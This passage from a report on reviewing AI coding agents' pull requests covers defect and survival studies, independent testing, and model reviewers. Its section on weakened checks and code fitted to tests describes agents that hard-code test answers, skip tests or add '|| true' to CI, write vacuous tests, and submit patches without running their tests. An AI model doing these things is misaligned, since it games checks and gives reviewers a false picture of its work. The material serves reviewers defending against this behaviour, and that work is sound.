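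This result relies on sorting commits by purpose, mostly with rules about file types and the wording of commit messages, and these rules can misclassify commits. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) gives the example of a commit titled "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow". A keyword rule counts it as a bug fix, although it changed almost only the formatting of 128 lines written by Devin.

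When they applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, agents' code received fewer bug fixes than human code if they classified commits by keywords first (0.68 times the rate) and more if they used language models (1.37 times). Chance could explain either result. Xia and Miller's rules may be more accurate than these keyword rules, since they closely matched a person's labels on 100 commits. *Who Finishes the Job?* depends less on how commits are classified, because it compared each fix with the change it was supposed to repair. On balance, agents' merged code in this period probably needed somewhat more fixing than human code, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

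### How long the code survives

Other researchers measure how long merged lines last before anyone changes or deletes them, on the assumption that bad code will soon need replacing. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman and colleagues test whether the method of measurement could explain why studies reached opposite conclusions. They followed the lines added by 2,802 pull requests, merged into 215 repositories before August 2025, to the end of that year.

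Most of the results are hazard ratios. A ratio of 0.8 means that, among lines nobody has changed yet, an agent's line is 20% less likely than a human's to change on any given day. A ratio above 1 means agents' lines change sooner.

The result for Devin, an agent to which developers hand over whole tasks, shows how easily the conclusion can reverse. By the end of 2025, people or agents had changed 21.5% of Devin's lines and 25.0% of the human lines, so Devin's code seemed to last slightly longer. But a single pull request to pdfme, a library for making PDF files, contained 41.7% of all Devin's lines, and hardly any of them changed. The published figures allow a rough calculation of what happens without it:

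| Devin's code | Lines added | Lines changed later | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 87,634 | about 18,800 | 21.5% |
| The pdfme pull request | 36,537 | about 1,750 | 4.8% |
| All the others | 51,097 | about 17,100 | about 33% |

Without that one pull request, the hazard ratio rises from 0.90 to 1.42, meaning Devin's lines changed more often than the human ones. Both ratios are valid. The first describes the average line, and almost half of Devin's lines were in pdfme. But a reviewer usually wants to know about the next pull request, so one enormous change should not count as much as hundreds of small ones.

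Rahman and colleagues tried several other ways of counting:

| Comparison of Devin's code with human code | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Each line counts once | 0.90 | 0.43–1.89 |
| The same, without the pdfme pull request | 1.42 | 0.87–2.34 |
| Each pull request counts once | 1.19 | 0.91–1.55 |
| Each block of consecutive lines counts once | 1.56 | 1.07–2.28 |
| Each line counts once, compared only within the same repository | 1.06 | 0.41–2.08 |

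Only the count by blocks shows a difference that chance would not easily explain, and even that result is doubtful. The researchers made 22 such comparisons across repositories, and in three of them Devin's code changed significantly sooner. When they randomly shuffled the labels "Devin" and "human", they got at least three such results about a third of the time.

The intervals are wide because lines in one repository don't change independently. One commit can rewrite hundreds of them. If the researchers had treated every line as independent, the interval in the first row would have shrunk to 0.88–0.91, and they could have reported with great confidence that Devin's code lasts longer. The same mistake would have made 15 of the 22 comparisons show the opposite.

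Other choices about how to count changes also affect the results. Some projects store copies of outside libraries or tool-generated files and replace them as a whole. Including these files raised the share of human lines that changed from 25.0% to 46.5%, mostly because of one large file. Tracking lines by line number, instead of following them when they move, made about two thirds of the recorded changes false.

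The result was more consistent for Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which Rahman and colleagues classify as agents that developers supervise. These agents' code lasted longer than human code in 42 of 44 estimates, though not all of the differences were statistically significant. Copilot accounted for most of the effect, as its lines were about a third less likely to change than human lines in the same repositories. This is evidence against the idea that projects quickly discard agents' code.

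The survival of a line of code unchanged isn't good evidence that it is sound. A line can survive because it works, because nobody uses it, because nobody understands it well enough to change it, or because nobody has noticed that it contains a security hole. Survival also varies widely between projects. In one repository, 17% of the lines written by supervised agents changed, compared with 93% of those written by humans. In another, the figures were 73% and 1%, although the agents had written only 30 lines there.

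The studies also counted different kinds of changes when measuring who revises agents' code. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, the agent that wrote the original change also opened 69.6% of the verified fixes. Rahman and colleagues found that people made 87.7% of the commits that first changed agents' lines. Both results can be true because most later changes to a line add features, reorganise files or adapt the code to something new, rather than fix a recent mistake.

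### How far to trust the comparisons

Researchers usually recognise an agent's work by an account name, a branch name or a signature in the commit message. Rahman and colleagues checked 325 pull requests that a widely used dataset attributes to agents. The agent had made substantial changes to the code in 88.9% of them, but a person had written the code in 6.2%. Among the pull requests attributed to people, an estimated 5.5% showed visible signs that an AI tool had written the code or the description. Code that a developer generated privately and submitted under their own name usually shows no such signs. These labelling errors tend to make the two groups look more alike, so the real differences may be larger than the measured ones.

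The studies of what happens after merging also leave out everything that reviewers rejected. The 4.5% is therefore the share of merged changes with a defect that got past review and that someone repaired in a separate pull request within a month, not the share of all the agents' changes with defects. It also excludes fixes that took longer or changed only other files.

Lighter review could explain part of the difference between agents and people. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite research by Duma in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. If people review each other's code more carefully than agents' code, more of the agents' mistakes would reach the shared codebase even if both groups made equally many. Consistent with this, Xia and Miller found that agents' lines changed sooner, relative to human lines, in projects that merged more pull requests without review.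 But those projects may also differ in many other ways.

Agents and people may also get different work. Developers might give agents routine jobs, which should produce fewer defects, or let them attempt changes nobody else had time for. Comparing code within one repository removes differences between projects but not between tasks. Improta and colleagues compared people and models on the same functions, but the models worked without the rest of the program. No study cited here combines identical tasks with normal working conditions.

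All the merged code in these comparisons dates from May 2026 or earlier, and the pull requests in *Who Finishes the Job?* and the survival study date from before August 2025. Agents have improved since, so the rates are probably out of date. The kinds of defect are a better guide, particularly where both older and newer models produced them.

### A reading list for the diff

Reviewers can use these findings to decide what to check more closely. The counts in the table are warnings from static analysers unless otherwise noted.

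| Defect | Evidence | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Outside input reaches a command or database query unchecked | Improta and colleagues: 13,419 command injections in GPT's Python functions, 2,243 in the human ones; injection also common in Claude Opus 4.8's answers to hard tasks | New lines that build a command or query out of a variable |
| Sensitive data in logs, or leftover debugging code | Improta and colleagues: 30,031 cases of sensitive data in logs in DeepSeek's Java functions, 3,736 in the human ones | Added lines that print or log something, especially in error handling |
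| Race condition | Improta and colleagues: 3,739 to 6,593 in the models' C functions, 3,089 in the human ones | A line that checks a file, balance or stock level, followed by a separate line that uses it |
| Unused parameter | Improta and colleagues: up to eight times as many in the models' Python functions | A name in a function's first line that never appears in its body |
| Vulnerable library | Xia and Miller: 1.10 times the human rate, and 1.15 times for severe vulnerabilities | New names or version numbers in the file that lists the project's libraries |
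| Duplicate of existing code | Mao and colleagues: less reuse across files | A new helper function; the original is elsewhere in the repository |
| Missing behaviour | Omissions were the largest class of defects in research by Guo and colleagues | No line at all; compare the diff with the statement of intent |

Static analysers can find many examples of the first five, so it makes sense to run one before reading the code. They can't determine whether a warning matters in this program. For example, an order number in the checkout's log may be what the support team needs, while a card number there would be a serious leak.

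The last two take more of the reviewer's own effort. To find a duplicate, the reviewer can search the repository for words that describe what the new function does, such as "retry", because the existing function may have a different name. To find missing behaviour, they can check the statement of intent against the diff, just as they check the agent's description. In the checkout change, the customer should see a message if the bank does not answer in time. If the diff contains the longer wait and the retries but nothing that displays a message, the change is incomplete, even if every line is correct. Passing tests provide little reassurance here, since the agent may have weakened them or written tests that would pass anyway.

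## Testing the change independently of its author

Reviewers who doubt an agent's tests can run their own checks. The results do not depend on who wrote the code or how convincing its description is, so reviewers do not have to decide how far to trust the author.

Methods for checking code without trusting its author are older than language models. In proof-carrying code, which Necula and Lee introduced in the 1990s, a program from an untrusted source comes with a mathematical proof that it obeys a safety rule, such as never touching another program's memory. The receiving computer runs a small checker and rejects the program if the proof does not fit the code. In 1998 Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed a similar method, translation validation, for compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. It compares each translation with its original, so nobody has to prove that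 the compiler is always correct. Checking a result is also often easier than producing it, as with a finished sudoku.

Both methods need a precise statement of what the program should do, and few pull requests have one. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, apply the principle to coding agents without requiring such a statement. They distinguish three kinds of evidence:

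- Testimony is whatever the agent wrote or recorded, such as "all tests pass". Test output in the session record counts as testimony too, because the reviewing side did not run the test.
- Structured evidence is material that a tool has selected and organised for the reviewer but not checked. For the checkout change, it might be a note that the request mentions a message to the customer and no changed line seems to display one.
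- Grounded evidence comes from a check that the reviewing side ran. The reviewer simulates a bank server that never answers, and sees whether the message appears.

### Mistakes that code and tests share

An agent that misunderstands a request will probably write tests with the same misunderstanding. Even separate authors make many of the same mistakes, according to an experiment by Knight and Leveson, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities write, without discussing it, a program that decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every version passed 200 acceptance tests, and Knight and Leveson found the shared mistakes by then running all the versions on a million random inputs.

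The versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs, more than one version failed. If the versions had failed independently, the published failure rates imply that this would have happened only about 126 times. About half of the faults involved more than one version. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student handled only one of these cases.

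Some supporters of N-version programming, which runs several versions of a program and uses the majority result, disputed the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The experiment also compared programs with each other, not with their tests, so applying it to agents is an inference. The inference seems safe, since code and tests written by the same agent are less independent than programs written by two students.

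Whoever writes the tests can still look at the change. Guo and colleagues suspected that a model that saw a patch (a proposed set of code changes) would write tests that favoured it. But in 32 cases they found no test that passed on the agent's patch and failed on the project's own solution. Tests written without seeing the patch performed worse.

Some tests that agents write cannot fail. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, categorizes these as "vacuous self-authored tests". The agent presents a new test as validation, but the test's condition is always true or the test never exercises the code in question. The checkout's "slow server" test is nearly as vacuous because its server answers immediately.

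### An integer that passes for a boolean

One of the patches that Guo and colleagues studied has a defect that a reviewer can easily miss but a single test run would reveal. The patch is for Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django's `isnull` filter selects database records according to whether a field is empty, and developers are supposed to give it a boolean value, `True` or `False`. Other values worked in simple queries but could silently give wrong results in more complicated ones, as Ericson reported in *Prevent using __isnull lookup with non-boolean value*. The task was to make Django raise an error for non-boolean values.

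OpenAI's GPT-5.4, working as the agent, added this check, in which `self.rhs` is the value the developer supplied:

```
if self.rhs not in (True, False):
    raise ValueError(...)
```

It reads like a direct translation of the request. In Python, however, the integer 1 equals `True`, and `in` tests for equality:

```
1 == True             # True
1 in (True, False)    # True, so the check raises no error
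isinstance(1, bool)   # False, so this version would have worked
```

The integers 0 and 1 therefore still get through, and they are the non-boolean values that developers are most likely to use.

The agent had also written a test that supplied 1 and expected an error. Judging from the code, this test would have failed. The agent tried to run it but couldn't because of technical problems, and it submitted the patch anyway. A reviewer who got the test to run would have found the defect without thinking about Python's rules for equality.

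Guo and colleagues gave this case to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and had it vote five times on each form of evidence. With only the request and the diff, it accepted the patch every time. With structured evidence, which included a note that the comparison "can be surprising for 0/1", it rejected the patch every time. Those rejections are weak evidence that it recognized the fault, because with the same kind of notes it also rejected about three quarters of the acceptable patches in the main set. When it saw that the project's official test had failed, it again rejected the patch every time, and with official results it rejected none of the acceptable patches.

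The official test may have been unfair to the agent, though. The discussion under Ericson's request shows that the maintainers first agreed that the code should raise an error and later decided to begin with a warning. The official test probably checks for a warning, so a patch that correctly raised an error would have failed too. The agent's patch is still defective because it accepts 1.

Official tests are often imperfect in this way. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in the benchmark SWE-bench Pro are broken. Some tests require details that the task description never mentions, and others let incomplete solutions pass. Guo and colleagues took most of their tasks from two older collections, one of which OpenAI had also found to be flawed, so some of the patches they count as defective are probably fine.

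### What reviewers decide with each kind of evidence

Guo and colleagues collected 411 agent sessions and used the projects' official tests to label each result as acceptable or defective. In the main set of 154 GPT-5.4 sessions, 101 results were defective. In 76 of these the patch left out something it needed, in 16 the agent changed no code, and in nine the patch broke something that had worked. Another 59 sessions came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The remaining 198, by GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, contained only correct patches and empty submissions, so they can be used to test how reviewers treat good work but not whether reviewers find real omissions. The agents had only 12 turns per task, so the high failure rate is weak evidence of how agents perform in normal use.

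The reviewers were six models, most of them from an older or smaller class than the agent. They could accept, reject or answer "uncertain". When they saw only the diff, which doesn't show omissions, they mostly accepted the patches. In a group of 32 cases that the researchers used to develop their method, Llama 3.1 8B accepted all nine patches with omissions, and GPT-4.1 caught 27% of the defects. Providing the full session record did not solve the problem. Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B caught only 17% of omissions with it.

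A correct hint helps reviewers catch defects. The researchers removed one necessary piece of logic from each of 15 correct patches and told the reviewers what was missing. Llama's catch rate, the share of defective patches it rejected, rose from 7% to 100%, and GPT-4.1's rose from 53% to 100%. On real patches, nobody knows in advance what is missing, so a tool has to guess. The table shows the outcomes for 122 sessions held out from development, 90 with defective results and 32 with acceptable ones. Over-rejection is the share of acceptable patches that a reviewer rejected.

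| Reviewer | Catch rate, structured evidence | Over-rejection, structured evidence | Catch rate, official test results | Over-rejection, official test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

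When given structured evidence, most of the six reviewers rejected good patches almost as readily as bad ones. The evidence made them more suspicious in general, so they rejected more of both. When given official test results, five of the six could tell good patches from bad. The largest model caught the smallest share of bad patches in both conditions, so size was a poor guide to a reviewer's quality.

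The near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look because the same official tests decided which patches counted as defective, so the reviewers only had to read the test results correctly. No such tests exist for a new change, so Guo and colleagues present this result as an upper limit on what a reviewer could achieve with ideal checks.

In 173 of the 198 false rejections that Guo and colleagues examined, Qwen 2.5 72B reported that the tests had failed while quoting evidence that they had passed. The researchers conclude that when a check gives a clear result, a program should act on it directly instead of passing it to a model to interpret.

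### How much an automatic rejection is worth

To find out how much of this works without official tests, Guo and colleagues built a review pipeline that stops at the first step to reach a decision:

1. Reject the submission if it changes no code.
2. Run a static analysis, and reject the patch if it introduced an error, such as using a name that nothing defines.
3. Have Gemini 2.5 Pro write a test from the request and the patch. Discard the test unless it fails on the old code because the requested behaviour is missing. If it also fails on the patched code, reject the patch. If it passes there, accept the patch.
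4. Otherwise, let Llama 3.1 8B vote five times to accept, reject or abstain.

On 121 of the GPT-5.4 sessions, the pipeline caught 76% of the defective results but also rejected 66% of the acceptable ones. To see what such a rejection is worth, suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 30% chance that a change is defective. Out of 1,000 changes like it, 300 would be defective and 700 acceptable:

```
defective and rejected:   0.76 × 300 = 228
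acceptable and rejected:  0.66 × 700 = 462
defective share of all rejected changes:  228 / (228 + 462) = 33%
```

The rejection raises the suspicion of a defect from 30% to 33%. The pipeline rejects 76% of defective changes and 66% of acceptable ones, so the likelihood ratio is 0.76 / 0.66, or about 1.15. A ratio of 1 would mean that a rejection carried no information. Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B with official test results has a ratio of about 11, which would raise the suspicion from 30% to 82%.

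The 66% is based on only 32 acceptable patches, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 49% to 81%. Even at the favourable end, a rejection would still be weak evidence, raising the suspicion to about 40%.

Patches that the pipeline accepted were no less likely to be defective than patches overall. The published rates imply that it accepted 19 patches, of which 15 (79%) were defective, compared with 74% of the whole set. On the 59 Gemini sessions, the catch rate was 80% and the over-rejection rate was 67%, about the same as before, even though the same model wrote both the patches and the tests in those sessions.

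The first three steps settled only 36 of the 121 cases. The rest went to Llama in the last step, which caused 19 of the 21 false rejections. A reviewer with better tools might not have helped much. GPT-4.1, which could search the repository and run commands, decided on 55% of a sample of 40 patches and was wrong on 36% of those, compared with 46% for the pipeline on the patches it decided in the same sample. However, GPT-4.1 ran less than one command per patch on average, so it hardly used its ability to test the code.

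The generated tests did somewhat better than the pipeline as a whole. When a test failed on both the old and the patched code, the patch was defective 82% of the time. Guo and colleagues call this strong evidence, but 74% of all the patches were defective. If patches with a usable test were defective as often as the rest, such a failure would raise a reviewer's estimate of the chance of a defect from 30% to about 41%. When the test passed on the patched code, only 30% of the patches were acceptable. Under the same assumption, a pass would lower the reviewer's estimate from 30% to about 26%, so one passing test is very little reason to approve a change.

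By reading a failing test, a reviewer can learn more from it than the pipeline did. Some of the generated tests required behaviour that nobody had requested and failed even on the project's own solution. A reviewer can recognise these by comparing them with the statement of intent before rejecting a change.

### Weakened checks and code fitted to the tests

Before running anything, the reviewer should find out whether the change has altered the checks themselves. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* recommends looking at test settings and automated checks before reading any application code, and blocking anything that weakens them until the submitter justifies it. The reviewer looks for:

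- tests that the change removes, renames or marks to be skipped;
- a lower threshold for how much of the code the tests must run;
- automated checks that no longer run on pull requests, or run only under new conditions;
- the text `|| true` after a test command, which makes the command report success even if the tests fail.

The agent may also have fitted the code to the tests. The crudest form is to store the expected answers. If the shop's tests convert 20 dollars into euros, the code might contain this:

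```
if amount == 20 and currency == "USD":
    return 18.40
```

*TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, checks code for values that match those in the tests and for conditions that match the exact test inputs. A reviewer can test for this by changing the input slightly. If the shop converts 20 dollars correctly but not 21, the code was written for the test. Less obviously, code may turn every error into the one type the test expects, so that it passes a test for that error but misreports unrelated failures. *TestJack* uses the session record only as supporting evidence, for example when it shows an agent reading a test file and then writing the same numbers into the program.

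It can be hard to tell whether code fits the requirement or only the tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an agent working on Carbon, a PHP library for dates. The agent noticed that the visible tests explicitly set the conversion factors to their defaults and required results from calendar arithmetic. It then made the code's behavior depend on whether the factors differed from the defaults. That rule might be reasonable, but the agent derived it from the tests, so a reviewer should try other settings.

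Deliberate cheating seems to be less common than tests that miss a fault. *SpecBench* (2026) compares agents' results on tests they can see with their results on hidden tests of the same requirements. One system exploited the visible tests, passing 97% of them and none of the hidden ones. Such exploits were rare, and failures to combine features were much more common. In a database task, agents often wrote separate code for selecting, joining and grouping records, which failed when a single query used all three. One system with this kind of fault passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The reviewer can look for such faults by testing features together. For the checkout, that could mean a slow bank server, a retry and a discount code in the same order.

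### Running new tests on the old code

A new test should fail on the code from before the change and pass on the code after it. To check this, the reviewer adds only the new test to the old version of the project and runs it, then runs the same test on the new version.

| Old code | New code | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The change adds the behaviour that the test checks |
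| Fails | Fails | The change lacks that behaviour, or the test requires too much |
| Passes | Passes | The test provides no evidence for the new behaviour |
| Passes | Fails | The change broke something, or deliberately altered it |

A test is evidence of new behaviour only if it fails on the old code and passes on the new. If a simulated bank server takes eight seconds to respond, the checkout should fail under the old limit of two seconds and succeed under the new limit of ten. The agent's "slow server" test passes on both versions, so the reviewer should discard it or restore the delay. Tests of behaviour that must not change, such as charging each order only once, should pass on both versions.

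The reviewer also has to check why a test failed. A test of uploaded files' permissions, which Gemini wrote for Guo and colleagues, failed on Django's old code with the message "384 != 420". These are the decimal forms of the permission codes 600, which lets only the file's owner read it, and 644, which lets others read it too. The request was about this difference, so the test failed for the right reason. A failure caused by a missing library, or by the test tool finding nothing to run, is not evidence about the change. In one trial, an unrelated error of this kind led the reviewing model to reject four out of five correct patches.

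A test can fail before the change and pass after it, yet check only part of the required behaviour. A generated test in another Django case had this flaw, so the patch passed it but failed the official tests. The reviewer therefore needs at least one test for each line of the statement of intent.

### Merged fixes that nobody measured

Some projects skip this step when they review performance fixes. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, September 2026) identified 1,262 pull requests by agents meant to make a program faster or less wasteful. Projects had merged 57% of those with a decision. Only 11% of all 1,262 included a performance test or benchmark, and reviewers asked for a measurement in 3% of the rejected ones.

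The researchers then chose 30 merged fixes that had changed at least one test, and built each program as it was before and after the fix. They ran the same operation on both at three sizes of input, 12 times per version and size, alternating between versions so that changes in the computer's load would affect both equally. They based the verdict on the largest size:

- 18 fixes made the program at least 5% faster and reached the improvement they claimed, if they gave a number.
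- Three made it faster, but by less than they claimed.
- Nine brought no significant gain or made it slower.

Most of the accompanying tests could not have revealed this. In 17 of the 28 fixes where the tests could run on the old code, the tests passed there too. Only two fixes had tests that failed on the old code because it was too slow. In four cases, the tests failed on the merged version.

A test for the build tool Rsbuild required a function to process 100 file paths within 100 milliseconds. The old code needed about 0.04 milliseconds, so the test would have passed even if the function had become 2,000 times slower. A useful limit lies between the old code's time and the new code's. If those times are close, the test can give false alarms on a busy computer, so small improvements need repeated measurements instead.

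The size of the input also matters. A change to a Java library replaced a simple search through a list with a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range left to search. The new search was 9% slower for the four entries in the pull request's test and 4.8 times as fast for 600 entries. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how many entries users normally have, so a reviewer should ask for that number before measuring.

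Qi and colleagues selected the 30 fixes partly because they were practical to run, without a network, database or user interface, so the failure rate of nine in 30 may not hold for all merged performance fixes. Still, the sample shows that a merge, even of a change with passing tests, is poor evidence of a speed-up.

### Choosing a stronger check

Ordinary tests cover only the examples someone thought of. Four other methods can find problems beyond those examples, but each needs something a reviewer may not have.

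| Method | Use on the checkout change | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property-based testing | Generate many random sequences of delays and errors, and check that the shop never charges an order twice | A rule that holds for all inputs, and a program that generates realistic ones | Rare inputs that it never generates, and rules that nobody stated |
| Mutation testing | Deliberately put faults into the new code, such as a limit of two seconds, and see whether a test fails | A test suite that passes and runs quickly | Behaviour that is missing from the code, since there is nothing to alter |
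| Differential testing | Process the same orders with the old and new versions and compare the prices | A second version to compare with, and someone to judge the differences | Faults that both versions share |
| Formal proof | Prove that no sequence of responses leads to a second charge | A precise specification, and a mathematical model of the program and the bank's server | Anything outside the specification or the model |

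Property-based testing is a good choice when the request contains a word such as "never", "always" or "only". In the Django case, the rule would be that every value except `True` and `False` causes an error. A tool that tried small integers would find the fault at once, but one that generated only text would miss it.

Mutation testing evaluates the tests, so it is useful when an agent has added many tests and the reviewer can't tell whether they check anything. Guo and colleagues cite a related method used at Meta, in which a model generates tests and the system keeps those that detect deliberately inserted faults.

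For most changes to existing code, differential testing probably gives the most information for the least effort, because the old version is already there and nobody has to write the expected results. Qi and colleagues generated tests for the changed lines in their 30 merged fixes and ran them on both versions. The outputs differed for 24 fixes. The difference was intended or harmless in ten, but the other 14 changed the program's behaviour in ways their descriptions did not mention. After one fix, the binary search could no longer find some entries if a user had added them in descending order. A fix to a rate limiter, which blocks clients that send too many requests, let a blocked client back in once more than 1,024 clients were active. None of the pull requests' own tests included such inputs. In the checkout change, the same method would expose the unexplained change to price rounding.

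A new feature has no old version to compare it with, but a second model can write another version from the same specification. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with this now that models have made programs cheap to produce. The reviewer should examine any input on which the versions disagree. Both versions may still be wrong when they agree, as the students' radar programs sometimes were.

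A formal proof is the only one of the four that can cover every possible input. A model can write the proof, and the reviewer doesn't have to trust the model because a checker verifies each step, as with proof-carrying code. But the reviewer must still read the statement being proved, because faulty code can satisfy it. For example, "The shop never charges an order twice" is also true of a shop that never charges anyone. The effort is easiest to justify for small pieces of code whose failure would be expensive, such as the function that charges a card.

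### Questions that tests cannot settle

All of these methods compare the code with a requirement, and the requirement may be wrong. In the discussion about Django's `isnull` filter, for example, the maintainer Mariusz Felisiak first rejected the request, then agreed that the filter should raise an error for non-Boolean values and proposed the correct `isinstance` check. Felisiak later realised that many developers probably used 1 and 0 in existing programs, which an error would break. Django therefore issued a warning first and introduced the error in a later version. The first proposal would have passed any test of the original request, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

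Tests also can't show whether a change belongs in the design. Copilot found that GitButler, a program for managing versions of code, repeatedly looked up the user's name and email address. It added a component that stored them for 30 seconds, with a test confirming that a second request did not repeat the lookup. A maintainer closed the pull request within 90 minutes because GitButler's query system "has caching built in", which made it a better place for the feature than a new component.

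An accurate measurement may still not show whether a change is useful. In a project called Thoth, Copilot postponed some slow loading work until the program received its first INIT command. According to the pull request, the module's load time fell from about 170 milliseconds to 13. The maintainer replied that "there is always an INIT", so every session would still do the same work a moment later.

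## Using a second model as reviewer

Code still needs a review for problems that no test covers, and a second model can do it. The model responds within minutes and can search the whole repository. But its comments can be wrong, so a team needs to know how often they are right.

### How a model reviewer works

The simplest model reviewer gets a diff in its prompt and returns comments. With only the checkout diff, it might question the ten seconds, but it couldn't notice that the project already has a retry function in another file. A reviewing agent can also search the repository, open files and sometimes run code.

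According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Anthropic's Code Review service reads the repository but cannot change it, and does not build or run the program. It posts comments on the relevant lines, ranked by severity. The handbook repeats the service's caution that a review without findings doesn't mean the code is free of errors.

Reviewing agents seldom run code, even when they are free to. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) logged reviews by ten models and found that 75% of the steps were reading and searching, and 8% were running code. Running code could still be valuable. While reviewing a change to the video downloader yt-dlp, Claude Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the program's code for reading them, and reported that the code found video identifiers on only two of nine livestream pages.

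The prompt determines how many comments reach the developer. By default, GitHub's Copilot CLI prompts the model to report only important findings, which spares developers trivial comments but can also leave out a real bug. A developer can instead ask for a longer list ranked by severity and read it from the top.

### How many known bugs models find

To measure what such reviewers catch, Yang and colleagues collected 1,000 past pull requests from 98 public projects, each with a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. A human reviewer had pointed out the bug before the merge in half of them, while in the rest it got past review and someone reported it later. The agents got the diff, the description and the repository as it was at the time, but no hint that there was a bug. Three models then judged whether any of an agent's first five comments identified the bug.

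| Reviewing model | Found, of bugs that human reviewers caught | Found, of bugs that got past review | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | $0.99–1.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | $0.51–0.72 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.50–2.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | $1.54–1.98 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | $2.55–3.38 |

Opus 5 found almost two thirds of the bugs that had got past review, which is a strong argument for adding a model reviewer. Progress was fast, with only about five months between the first and last rows, and models released since July 2026 probably do better.

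The results don't show that models review better than people. Human reviewers scored 50% only because the researchers chose half the bugs from those that reviewers had caught, and the test excludes bugs that nobody ever noticed. False alarms also don't affect the score. Opus 5 made about six comments per review, and nobody checked whether the ones that didn't match the known bug were correct.

Yang and colleagues calculate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, which is all of the first half and 64.2% of the second. That assumes people who read the model's comments still find everything they would have found alone. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which reviewers with AI assistance found more minor issues but no more serious ones, which gives some reason to doubt that assumption. A reviewer who wants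 an independent second opinion would therefore do better to write down their own concerns before reading the model's.

The agents did worse on private code, with performance dropping by up to 25.5% on 800 similar tasks from two repositories at one large company. Only 22.8% of the bugs in these tasks were visible in the diff alone, compared with 46.1% in the public projects, and this difference explains about a fifth of the performance gap. Models may also have seen some of the public projects' later fixes during training, which would inflate their scores on those projects.

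The agents were less likely to find the bug in large diffs and in diffs that mixed program code, tests and settings. Their odds of finding it were about half as high in pull requests that fixed an earlier bug as in those that added a feature, perhaps because they concentrated on whether the fix worked and overlooked what else it broke. Agents were better than people at finding severe bugs, while people were better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain.

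### Bugs in files the agent had read

When the agents missed a bug, they had usually opened the file that contained it. The six strongest models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%.

In a few cases, the author's words misled the models. One change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, contained a faulty condition. The pull request's description and a code comment both stated what the condition was supposed to do, and every model endorsed the faulty condition. In a change to the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it.

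Coding agents produce fluent descriptions and comments, so this weakness matters more when a model wrote the change. A team could give the reviewing model the human-written statement of intent first and the agent's description only on a second pass. Withholding the agent's account entirely would probably go too far, because reviewing models in the experiment by Luo and colleagues found more problems when they had the agent's messages.

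### Same model or a different one

A team must also decide how far to separate the reviewer from the author. A model that reviews its own code in the same conversation works from all its earlier assumptions. A new session removes those assumptions, but the model still has the same training, and even a different model probably learned from much of the same public code.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes the theoretical case for separating the reviewer from the author. A second check helps only to the extent that it misses different defects from the first. Suppose the author and the reviewer each miss 30% of defects. If their mistakes are independent, 9% of defects get past both, but if they miss the same ones, 30% do and the review adds nothing.

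A second model's errors are only partly independent of the first's. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four options per question, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more similar errors, so switching to another leading model may bring less independence than a team expects. However, reviews by the same model also differ. Their shared findings made up only 52.2% of all distinct findings.

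In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote solutions to what appear to be contest programming problems, then reviewed and revised their own solutions and each other's.

| Author | Reviewer | Failing solutions fixed | Working solutions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 |
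| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 |

The reviewer's ability seems to have mattered more than whether it was a different model from the author. The weaker model's code improved after review by either model, but the stronger model's code got worse when the weaker model revised it. The damage in the last row happened because the reviewer could rewrite the code, so a reviewer that only comments is safer.

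Yang and colleagues also tried combining several reviews into one. The table shows the bugs found in the first five comments, starting from a single review by GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Method | Found, of bugs that human reviewers caught | Found, of bugs that got past review | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.50–2.03 |
| One review, prompt asking for a longer list | 71.3% | 54.0% | $1.36–1.81 |
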